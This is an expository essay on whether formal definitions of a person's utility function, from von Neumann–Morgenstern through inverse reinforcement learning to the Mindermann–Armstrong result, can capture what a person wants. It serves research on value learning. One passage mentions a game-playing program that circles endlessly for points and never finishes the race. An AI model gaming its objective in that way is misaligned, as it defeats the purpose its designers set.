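# Whether a formal definition of a person's utility function captures what that person wants

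## What a utility function is and what it would have to match

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that a person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher average, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Economists and decision theorists have long used such functions to describe choice. Since about 2000, some computer scientists have instead started from a person's behaviour and tried to define mathematically the utility function that the person is pursuing, so that a machine could find it and act on it. Whether such a definition can capture what the person wants depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what is meant by "want", which covers several different things.

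### From a ranking to a number

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order can represent these preferences, but they don't determine how she should choose between gambles. Suppose four outcomes are numbered 0, 2, 4 and 5. A coin toss between the outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between those numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But if the numbers show only the order of preference, the 5 could just as well be a 10. The second toss would then average 5 and look better than the first.

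Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got around this by using gambles to measure utility. Suppose the traveller is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she is indifferent between the two options. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Since she finds Bangkok exactly as good as the lottery, its utility is also 3/4. If she had been indifferent when the chance of Cardiff was 1/10, Bangkok's utility would have been 0.1, only slightly higher than Amsterdam's.

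The numbers also apply to gambles she hasn't been asked about. She should prefer Bangkok to an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, but she should prefer an 80 percent chance of Cardiff and a 20 percent chance of Amsterdam to Bangkok. Setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok has to be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Each new number is four times the old one, plus one.

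| Option | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam | 0.5 | 3 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 |
| 80% Cardiff, 20% Amsterdam | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 |

Both columns put the options in the same order, so no choice she could make would give a reason to prefer one scale over the other. Her preferences fix her utility only up to scale and zero point, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The table would therefore look the same whether she loved Cardiff or merely thought it the least bad option. For the same reason, adding her utilities to another person's requires a further assumption.

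The calculation took for granted that she judges a lottery by its weighted average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this follows from four conditions on her preferences:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
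- *Continuity*: when one option lies between two others, some lottery over the outer two is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
- *Independence*: if she likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she also likes a 30 percent chance of Bangkok at least as much as a 30 percent chance of Amsterdam, provided that the other 70 percent is the same in both.

The usual defence of transitivity is that a person who violates it can lose money for nothing. If she swaps Amsterdam for Bangkok, then Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pays ten dollars to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, she ends up where she began, ten dollars poorer. Continuity looks doubtful when one of the outcomes is death, because many people think that no chance of dying, however small, is worth ten dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar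 bill.

According to the theorem, a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Any two such functions differ only in scale and zero point. A person whose preferences break any of the conditions has no such function. People's choices break the conditions in some well-known experiments, and some critics conclude that humans have no utility function at all. The conditions also don't restrict what a person cares about, so someone who cares only about the number of red cars in Cardiff can meet all four.

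The theorem also leaves open what a preference is. Many economists have treated preferences as dispositions to choose, which they call revealed preferences. Completeness then holds automatically, because faced with two options she has to do something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, and they use that judgement to explain the choice. Completeness is then a substantive requirement that she may not meet, because she may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. The utility function summarises either her choices or her judgements, depending on which the theorem is applied to.

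The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that one can treat utility as basic and work out from it what a person should prefer, or treat preferences as basic and derive utility from them. Speaking of the function a person is *pursuing* suggests the first view, in which something in her guides what she does, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction only derives utility from preferences.

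### Choices spread over time

Choosing a holiday is a single decision, but most of what a person does is a long series of small ones. The mathematics for such a series comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Its basic terms apply to people as well as to programs.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, and the sum of these numbers over time is the utility. For a woman who cycles to work, it might assign minus one for every minute on the road, minus thirty for arriving soaked, and plus twenty for arriving before nine. The total is the utility of that morning. Some wants are hard to divide this way. If she wants to visit her mother every other Sunday, the value of a visit today depends on whether she went last week, and a reward function can express that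 only if its description of today includes a record of the past. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the limits of using reward functions to represent preferences.

A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation, including situations it never meets. The cyclist's policy covers the mornings she has had, and also a morning when the bridge is shut or someone has stolen her bicycle. Even a complete diary of her rides would therefore record only a small part of her policy, so a definition that takes the policy as its input requires far more than anyone could observe.

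The *description complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Mathematicians also call it Kolmogorov complexity and write it K. A string of a million zeros has a very low K, since a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. K is useful here because it measures how contrived an explanation is. For example, "she dislikes getting wet" is a shorter explanation of when she would take the bus than a list of all the mornings on which she would take it.

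### Four senses of "want"

With the mathematical object in hand, there is still the matter of what it should match. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether he would want a machine to do what he intends or what is good for him, and distinguishes six possible targets, from literal instructions through revealed and ideal preferences to interests and values. For the wants of a single person, four senses matter most:

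- what she chooses, meaning the option she in fact takes;
- what she feels drawn to, meaning the pull she notices, whether or not she gives in to it;
- what she endorses on reflection, meaning the wants she would approve of after informed and unhurried thought;
- what is good for her, whether or not she knows it or cares.

On an ordinary day these often agree, which is why people use one word for all of them. They can also differ, even over something as small as a tap on a phone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a person who clicks on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting her values. A more detailed example is a woman in bed with her phone at half past eleven at night. She taps a headline about a celebrity's lawsuit, mostly because her thumb was already there. She feels drawn to a conversation with a man she met last week, and it takes some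 effort to leave it alone. If someone asked her the next day, with time to think, she would say she should have read the long article on the closure of the local hospital, because she has a vote on it. Putting the phone down and sleeping would have been good for her, since she is coming down with flu and has not noticed.

The last two senses seem to differ even when she is fully informed. Had she known about the flu, she might have endorsed sleeping, but she might also have preferred to read the article and be ill for an extra day. Some accounts of well-being define a person's good as what she would want for herself if fully informed, which could suggest that the two senses are one. But people do endorse things that are bad for them, for the sake of others or of a cause, and it seems wrong to rule that out by definition.

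A news service that counts the tap as her preference will offer her more stories about lawsuits. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, existing systems tend to give people what their clicks suggest they want, despite an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. *Position* (2024) tabulates Gabriel's targets with the objections to each. The problems it lists for revealed preferences include that people prefer things that harm them and that preferences adapt to circumstances, as when someone stops wanting what she has learned she cannot have. Researchers would then need to correct the preferences they observe, and the standard for correcting them has to come from one of the other three senses.

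The first sense is still useful. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, grants that treating preferences as a black box has served economists well, since it lets them model behaviour without knowing the reasons behind it. For example, a shop can decide how many umbrellas to stock by predicting how many people will buy, without knowing why they want them.

### What would count as a wrong definition

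Friends and colleagues can work from a vague idea of what someone wants, because they can ask, and can stop when something looks off. A maximising machine needs an exact objective. Gabriel quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if we cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we *really desire*". King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and in a sense so did the researchers who trained a program to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. The program circled endlessly for points and never finished the race. Gabriel adds that maximising an objective that is almost right can still be disastrous.

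Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that "human values" is far too loose a phrase to give to a machine. Sotala argued in 2016 that existing proposals for machines that learn human values did not satisfactorily define those values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that AI researchers have largely assumed that values can be inferred from behaviour, without considering alternatives.

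Suppose a proposed definition is given all the input it calls for, without error, and as much computing time as it needs. The definition fails if it then returns a utility function that the person, or any informed observer, would say is not what she wants.

Sotala describes a children's task that shows how a definition of what someone wants can fail. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that she will get the treats from the tray she does *not* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway. If what a child wants is defined as what she chooses, then a complete record of her trials, together with the fact that she understood the rule, implies that she prefers two treats to five. The child would deny this, and so would anyone who watched her. Another thousand trials would only add support for the wrong answer. A definition based on her whole policy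 might do better, since the same child presumably grabs the larger pile whenever grabbing works. But it would still need a reason to treat the grabbing as evidence of what she wants and the pointing as a mistake.

Having too little data, or being unable to compute a definition, is different from having the wrong definition. If the traveller has said only that she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, no method can place Bangkok on her scale, but a few more answers will fix that. No program can compute the description complexity K of every object, however long it runs, so a definition that uses K exactly cannot be carried out as written. That definition may still be correct, and engineers could look for approximations to it. But defining the tallest person in Lyon as the one with the largest shoes is a mistake that measuring every foot in the city would not fix.

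Whether a definition fails also depends on its *intended target*, which is what it was meant to capture. A formula meant to summarise purchases can succeed even if the buyer regrets half of them. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates the claim that a utility function is often a useful model of human preferences from the claim that, with enough time and resources for reflection, a given person's values would converge on some utility function. The first claim can hold even if the function makes many errors. The second requires a function that the person would endorse, as does a machine that will act on the result without checking with the person again. A person who says the function is mistaken can be wrong, since people misjudge their own motives, as do observers. The clearest failures are cases like the child's, where both the person and observers would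 reject the answer.

Researchers have worked out two families of definition in enough detail to test this way. The older is inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the reward function that best explains observed behaviour. The newer is the agency measure of Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, which scores a whole policy by how well it can be explained as skilled pursuit of a simple utility function.

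## Reading preferences off behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for a reward function that the policy would maximise. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of this problem for control systems in 1964, and in the 1970s economists took it up as a way to find utility functions from observations (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form in machine learning.

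### From a policy to a reward function

The definition takes the person's policy and her environment as inputs. The environment consists of the situations she can be in, the actions open to her, the chance that each action leads to each next situation, and a discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for every step she has to wait. The output is any reward function that makes the policy *optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

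Suppose that the woman who cycles to work takes the bus when it is raining and cycles when it is dry. To test a candidate reward function, imagine that she departs from her policy once and then goes back to it. If no single departure of this kind would raise her expected total, the policy is optimal. Write Q(s, a) for the total she can expect if she takes action a in situation s and follows her policy π from then on. The policy is optimal exactly when

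Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every situation s and every action a.

Her choice of transport doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, so everything after today cancels out and two conditions remain. The bus must be at least as good as the bicycle when it rains, and the bicycle must be at least as good as the bus when it is dry. If a wet ride gave her a cold, the comparison would also have to include the following week.

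A reward function that assigns −30 to getting soaked and −10 to paying the bus fare meets both conditions. So does one that gives her a point for whatever she does and nothing for anything else. A function that is zero everywhere also meets them, because no policy can then earn more reward than hers. The same holds for every policy in every environment, so no amount of evidence can rule this function out.

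Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding a rule that favours the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a form of the rule that adds up, over all situations, the gap in value between the action taken and the next best one, then subtracts a penalty for large rewards. The rule excludes the all-zero function, but nothing in the cyclist's behaviour supports the rule itself, since she might only slightly prefer the bus in the rain.

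### Allowing for mistakes

Real people are also less consistent than an optimal policy. Suppose a person chooses between A and B ten times and picks A nine times. If we assume she always chooses optimally, she would pick both only if they were equally good, so her nine choices of A would show no preference for it.

Researchers therefore often assume that she is *noisily rational*: she chooses better options more often, but sometimes slips. In the common form of this assumption, the probability that she takes an action is proportional to

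exp(β × value),

where the value of an action is the total she can expect if she takes it and then acts as well as possible. The number β measures how reliable she is. When β is 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes close to always picking the best option.

For a single choice between A and B, with utilities u(A) and u(B), this gives

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (u(A) − u(B))).

The observed ratio is 9 to 1. Its natural logarithm equals β × (u(A) − u(B)), so the inferred gap in utility is ln 9 / β, or about 2.2 / β.

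| How often she picks A | Inferred gap if β = 1 | Inferred gap if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times in 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 times in 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 99 times in 100 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Every time | Infinite | Infinite |

Her choices determine only β times the gap. A reliable chooser who mildly prefers A and an unreliable one who strongly prefers it would produce the same record of choices. Setting β to 1 is harmless if it only sets the unit of utility, but not when her reliability varies. If she picks A nine times in ten in the morning and six times in ten late at night, a model with a single β implies that she likes A less at night, though she may just be tired. The last row of the table is also a problem, since hardly anyone who always orders tea prefers it infinitely to coffee. In practice, researchers can start from a prior view about which gaps are plausible.

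Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at a similar formula while trying to predict taxi drivers' routes. They looked for a probability distribution over whole routes that matched the drivers' averages, such as miles on each type of road and number of left turns, and otherwise favoured no route over another. In the resulting distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, with no separate β. Two papers from 2007 had already used the action-by-action version given above.

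The two versions can imply different preferences for the same driver. Suppose three routes lead to the airport, two of them share their first street, and she uses each route a third of the time. Under the route version, she is indifferent between them. Under the action version, she has two options at the first junction and takes the shared street twice as often, so she seems to dislike the separate route by ln 2 / β, or about 0.7/β.

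Ziebart and colleagues had over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh. They fitted their model to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest. On average, the predicted route shared about 79 percent of its distance with the real one, compared with 77 percent for the action version and 72 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The learned reward function therefore predicts driving somewhat better than travel time does. It is harder to tell whether it describes what the drivers want, since a driver who avoids the motorway may dislike it or may be following a passenger's instructions.

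### What the formula takes for granted

The noisily rational formula treats every departure from the best option as random error. The child in the earlier example gets the treats from the tray she does not point at. If she points at the five treats nine times in ten, she ends up with two treats nine times in ten, and the formula implies that she prefers two treats to five by 2.2 / β. It treats the one time in ten that she gets five as the error. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that repeated mistakes distort this kind of inference. Some researchers have built particular failings, such as procrastination, into the assumed model of the person.

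Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give an argument for the formula when an observer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. They show that, of all the distributions over choices with that average shortfall, the exponential one assumes the least beyond it. But an observer of the child also knows which way her mistakes go, and the formula doesn't include that information.

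The formula also assumes that slips become rarer at a particular rate as the gap between the options grows, which lets it turn frequencies into amounts. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that under this assumption a noisy judge who compares sequences of events reveals more about her reward function than a perfect one does. A perfect judge reveals only which sequence is better, while a noisy one also reveals by how much, because she errs more often when the two are close. Skalse and colleagues add that this doesn't hold for many other kinds of noise. If her errors come from inattention and are equally common whatever the size of the gap, the amounts that the formula returns are meaningless.

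### When the person is teaching

Inferring a person's reward function correctly does not settle what a machine should do with it. A robot that watches someone every morning can infer that she wants coffee, but it would not help her by wanting coffee for itself. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) propose that the robot should instead maximise her reward while uncertain what it is. Researchers now often call this set-up an *assistance game*. The human knows the reward function, and the robot starts with a probability for each candidate. They see each other's actions, and both receive the reward that the human's function assigns, so both benefit when the human teaches the robot what that function is.

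In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. The robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. The best choice on her own turn is to make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expected her to choose this way would conclude only that θ was below 0.5. It would act on the average of the remaining possibilities, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gets 1.00 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the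 robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The preferences we can infer from her action therefore depend on why she is doing it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows that a machine is learning from her has good reason to act differently.

An assistance game doesn't define what she wants, however. It assumes that she has a reward function, that the function stays the same throughout the game, and that she knows it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games, which also removes the need to assume that the human is rational. But the robot still needs some model of how her actions depend on her reward function, because otherwise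 it couldn't learn anything about that function from her actions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the original game takes place in a single environment, so the ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning remain.

### Corrections, instructions and ratings

People also reveal what they want by speaking, by pushing a machine away and by switching it off. Jeon and colleagues argue that one can treat all of these as noisily rational choices, which they call *reward-rational*. To apply the formula, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each option stands for.

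| What she does | What else she could have done | What the formula infers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two robot movements | Pick the other | The movement she picked is probably better |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Push it differently | The path her push produces is probably better than those other pushes would produce |
| Says "Do not go over the water" | Say something else | Paths that fit her sentence are probably better, on average, than paths that fit other sentences |
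| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Stopping there is probably better than what the robot was about to do |

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may get the list of alternatives wrong. The last row shows how this could matter. If leaving the robot running is treated as a choice, it counts as evidence that she approves of what the robot is doing, but she may be in the next room or may not know there is a switch.

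This approach uses evidence that a record of her actions would leave out, including what she says she wants after thinking about it. But it treats all the evidence as bearing on the same reward function. The woman with the phone at half past eleven tapped the celebrity story, then said the next day that she should have read about the hospital. The approach treats the tap and the statement as two noisy signs of a single preference. The preference it infers depends on how often she does each and how reliable the designer takes taps and statements to be. If he decides that statements deserve more weight, he is relying on a view about which sense of "want" matters, and that view doesn't come from the formula.

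The same kind of formula is used to train language models. People see two answers to a question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, so that the probability of preferring the first answer is

exp(score 1) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2)).

This is the two-option formula with β set to 1. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Because the ratings usually come from many people, the formula also treats disagreement between them as noise. If ten people judge the same pair and nine prefer the first answer, the formula gives a gap of 2.2, the same as for one person who picked A nine times in ten. But all ten may have been quite certain, and the one who disagreed may have wanted something different.

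### Which ambiguities matter

Several reward functions can fit a person's behaviour without causing a problem if they differ only in scale and zero point, which are as arbitrary here as in the traveller's utilities. Amin and Singh show that changing them leaves an agent's best policies the same in every environment.

*Reward shaping* is a less obvious case. Give the cyclist ten extra points whenever she reaches the bridge and take ten away whenever she leaves it. By the time she gets to work the two have cancelled, so she has no new reason to cross the bridge or to avoid it. In general, let Φ be any function that gives a number to each situation, and let γ be the discount factor. For a step from situation s to situation s′, the shaped reward is

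new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal, so it is harmless if a machine only has to act for her. But the two functions differ about what she likes in her morning. One implies that she loves arriving at the bridge and hates leaving it, and none of her choices could show which function is right.

Other ambiguities are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose the cyclist can't check the forecast and it rains on half of all mornings. A reward function that gives minus 30 for a wet ride and zero for a dry one averages minus 15. One that gives 1,000 for a wet ride and minus 1,030 for a dry one has the same average, so in this city the two lead to the same choices. If she moves somewhere with rain on one morning in ten, the averages become minus 3 and minus 827, and a machine that had learned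 the second function would never let her cycle. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment can imply anything about actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in another.

Observing someone in several environments can remove this kind of ambiguity. Amin and Singh describe a mouse that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, which it sometimes passes on the way. If the experimenters move the walls so that x is eleven steps away and y is four, and the mouse goes to y and stays there, then y must be worth something to it. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a fifth, y must be worth at least about 21 percent as much as x, because x is seven steps farther away and 0.8 to the power of 7 is about 0.21.

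An experimenter who could arrange any environment would need surprisingly few environments to infer an agent's preferences. In Amin and Singh's procedure, she first offers the agent direct choices to find its best and worst situations. She then uses gambles to place each remaining situation between those two, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's method placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Amin and Singh grant that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings.

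Cao and colleagues show that observing a noisy agent in two environments can be enough to determine its rewards, except for an added constant. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k unknown rewards. The agent's policy in one environment gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so n rewards are left undetermined. Observing the agent in a second environment, or with a second discount factor, can provide the missing information if the environments differ enough and the amount of noise is known.

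These results require the person's reward function to stay the same across environments, which is doubtful for someone who moves to a new city and comes to like it. They also require her to act optimally, or to be noisy in a way the observer already knows. Mindermann and Armstrong show that watching her in more environments may not help if the observer has to infer how rational she is from the same behaviour.

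## Two buttons and a behaviour that fits opposite preferences

In the forum post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Stuart Armstrong describes an agent that can press two buttons, 0 and 1. It presses button 0 on every turn until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses button 1. If the outsider presses the switch again, the agent goes back to button 0. It shuts down after a fixed number of turns. This is the agent's whole program, so watching it for longer would reveal nothing more.

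Armstrong gives three accounts of what it wants:

- It wants to press button 0, and the switch overrides it, as coercive brain surgery might override a person.
- It wants to press button 1, and the switch frees it to do so, much as someone might at last escape from tiresome social obligations.
- It wants to press whichever button the switch selects, because the switch changes which one it enjoys.

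Someone who wanted to help the agent would have to choose between these accounts. If the first is right, he should keep the outsider away from the switch. If the second is right, he should press the switch immediately. If the third is right, it makes no difference whether he presses it.

One reader asked why we shouldn't just say that the agent wants nothing. A pen with a retractable tip also behaves differently after someone presses a button, and it seems odd to ask what the pen wants. Someone also suggested in the comments that the question makes more sense for an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and chooses between them. People do this, so the comparison with a pen doesn't fit them well. But they do it imperfectly, and an observer who doesn't know how imperfectly has the same trouble working out what they want as in the two-button case.

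### Splitting a policy in two

Mindermann and Armstrong turn this into a theorem. They treat a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into her policy π. The planner includes all her skill, biases and forgetfulness. A pair fits her policy if

p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows her complete policy π and everything about her environment, so he can predict her perfectly. He only has to split π into p and R.

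According to the theorem, any reward function fits any policy π, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Conversely, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy.

Take the woman who cycles when it is dry and takes the bus when it rains. All of these pairs fit everything she would ever do:

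| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible but imperfect | Negative for getting soaked, slightly negative for paying the fare | She would rather pay than get wet |
| *Indifferent*: outputs her policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| *Greedy*: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | She wants only to do what she does |
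| *Anti-greedy*: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing exactly what she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |
| The sensible planner, reversed | The first reward function with its sign flipped | She loves getting soaked and is terrible at arranging it |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the three middle pairs *degenerate*. In the last pair, the reversed planner flips the sign of any reward function it receives and then plans as the sensible planner would. The reward function in that pair is already negated, so the two sign changes cancel and she still takes the bus.

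A machine that has to act for her without knowing which pair is right could do a lot of harm. Its *regret* under a reward function is the best total that any policy could achieve minus the total that its own policy achieves. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017: for any policy π the machine might follow,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

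Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function leaves it with at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose the best policy earns 100 and the worst earns 0 under one reward function, and no other reward function has a wider range. If the machine's policy earns 70, its regret is 30. If the true reward function is the same one with its sign flipped, the best policy earns 0 and the machine's earns −70, so its regret is 70. The two regrets add up to 100 for any policy, so one of them must be at least 50.

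This is a worst case, and it should not worry anyone who has good reason to think the cyclist doesn't love getting soaked. But that reason has to come from something other than her behaviour, which fits both reward functions.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

The obvious reply is that it is ridiculous to suppose the person loves being soaked and plans backwards. Scientists have many theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simpler ones, so the observer could likewise choose the pair with the lowest description complexity K.

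Mindermann and Armstrong show that the degenerate pairs do very well on this test. The shortest program that outputs a pair fitting her policy can be made to output the policy itself by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. One more instruction turns the policy into a planner that ignores its input, which is paired with a reward of zero. A different instruction produces the reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy does. These additions are short, and their length doesn't depend on how complicated she is. If the shortest program has a million bits and the additions take 200, the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,200 bits each. Reversing the sensible pair takes only two minus signs.

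But program lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the string "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the additions above are short, and they acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open question. The restriction seems mild, since ordinary languages can express each addition in a few lines.

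The choice of language matters more when two pairs have almost the same length. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves a theory's probability. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the sensible pair is about a thousand times as likely as its reverse. But control engineers often write objectives as quantities to minimise. In a language designed for them, the shorter description might be the reversed pair, a planner that minimises together with a positive number for getting soaked. A machine that treated that pair's numbers as rewards would try to get her wet. Someone still has to tell the observer whether a high number is good or bad.

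Mindermann and Armstrong also make the stronger claim that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They offer this as a conjecture, with three arguments for it.

One argument is that the sensible pair has to specify every bias precisely. For example, in a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is weak because a person's complete policy already includes how much she would pay for chocolate after seeing any number, so the detail makes the degenerate pairs longer too.

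A better argument is that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. An observer who knows the policy would therefore have to make many further choices to pick out one pair, and specifying those choices takes extra bits. Anyone who has the pair can compute the policy, so the pair is longer than the policy by roughly that many bits.

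But that number could be small. Suppose the shortest program for the cyclist's behaviour works by representing what she wants and then planning imperfectly to get it. An observer with unlimited computing time could find that program and read the sensible pair off it. Whether human behaviour has such a program is an open question, and disagreement between observers is only indirect evidence about it. The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one. This adds little, because none of them had a complete policy to work from.

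Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, its reverse would be only slightly longer. Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude them, but would allow a patchwork that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

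### Looking inside

The theorem allows the planner to be any function from reward functions to policies. But a real person plans with a particular brain, and an observer who could examine it might rule out most of these functions.

Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice must call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. If her program estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was above one half, an observer who could read it would conclude that she wants the money.

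He would be relying on the program's labels, though, because he has to know that the quantity called "chance of winning" is her estimate of her chance of winning. Quantities in a brain have no labels. He could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, which is how her friends would find out. But Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people already make many assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour when they interpret each other this way. Reading the program is not always enough either, since Armstrong's two-button agent remains ambiguous even though we know its whole program.

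### What the observer has to assume

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely and which behaviour counts as roughly rational. The observer can't derive these from behaviour alone. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. For example, when a woman runs for a train and misses it, everyone on the platform assumes she wanted to catch it.

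Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the same difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In the "easy" problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considers this wide open. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would only let a machine imitate her, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, the machine would have to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. He thinks simple models of error are good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

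In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program could learn the planner from data. They simulated people walking around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, some looked only a few steps ahead, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones. Each type also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues used a neural network to model the planner and measured how much of the available reward an optimal agent would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

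| How the method treated the planner | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assumed that they are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the method assumes that people are close to rational. Without that assumption, it learned almost nothing useful about what they wanted, but it still predicted their behaviour well. For the simulated person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72 percent of her moves on new grids without the assumption and 64 percent with it. The version that predicted her moves better was far worse at finding her preferences, which is a small example of Christiano's point.

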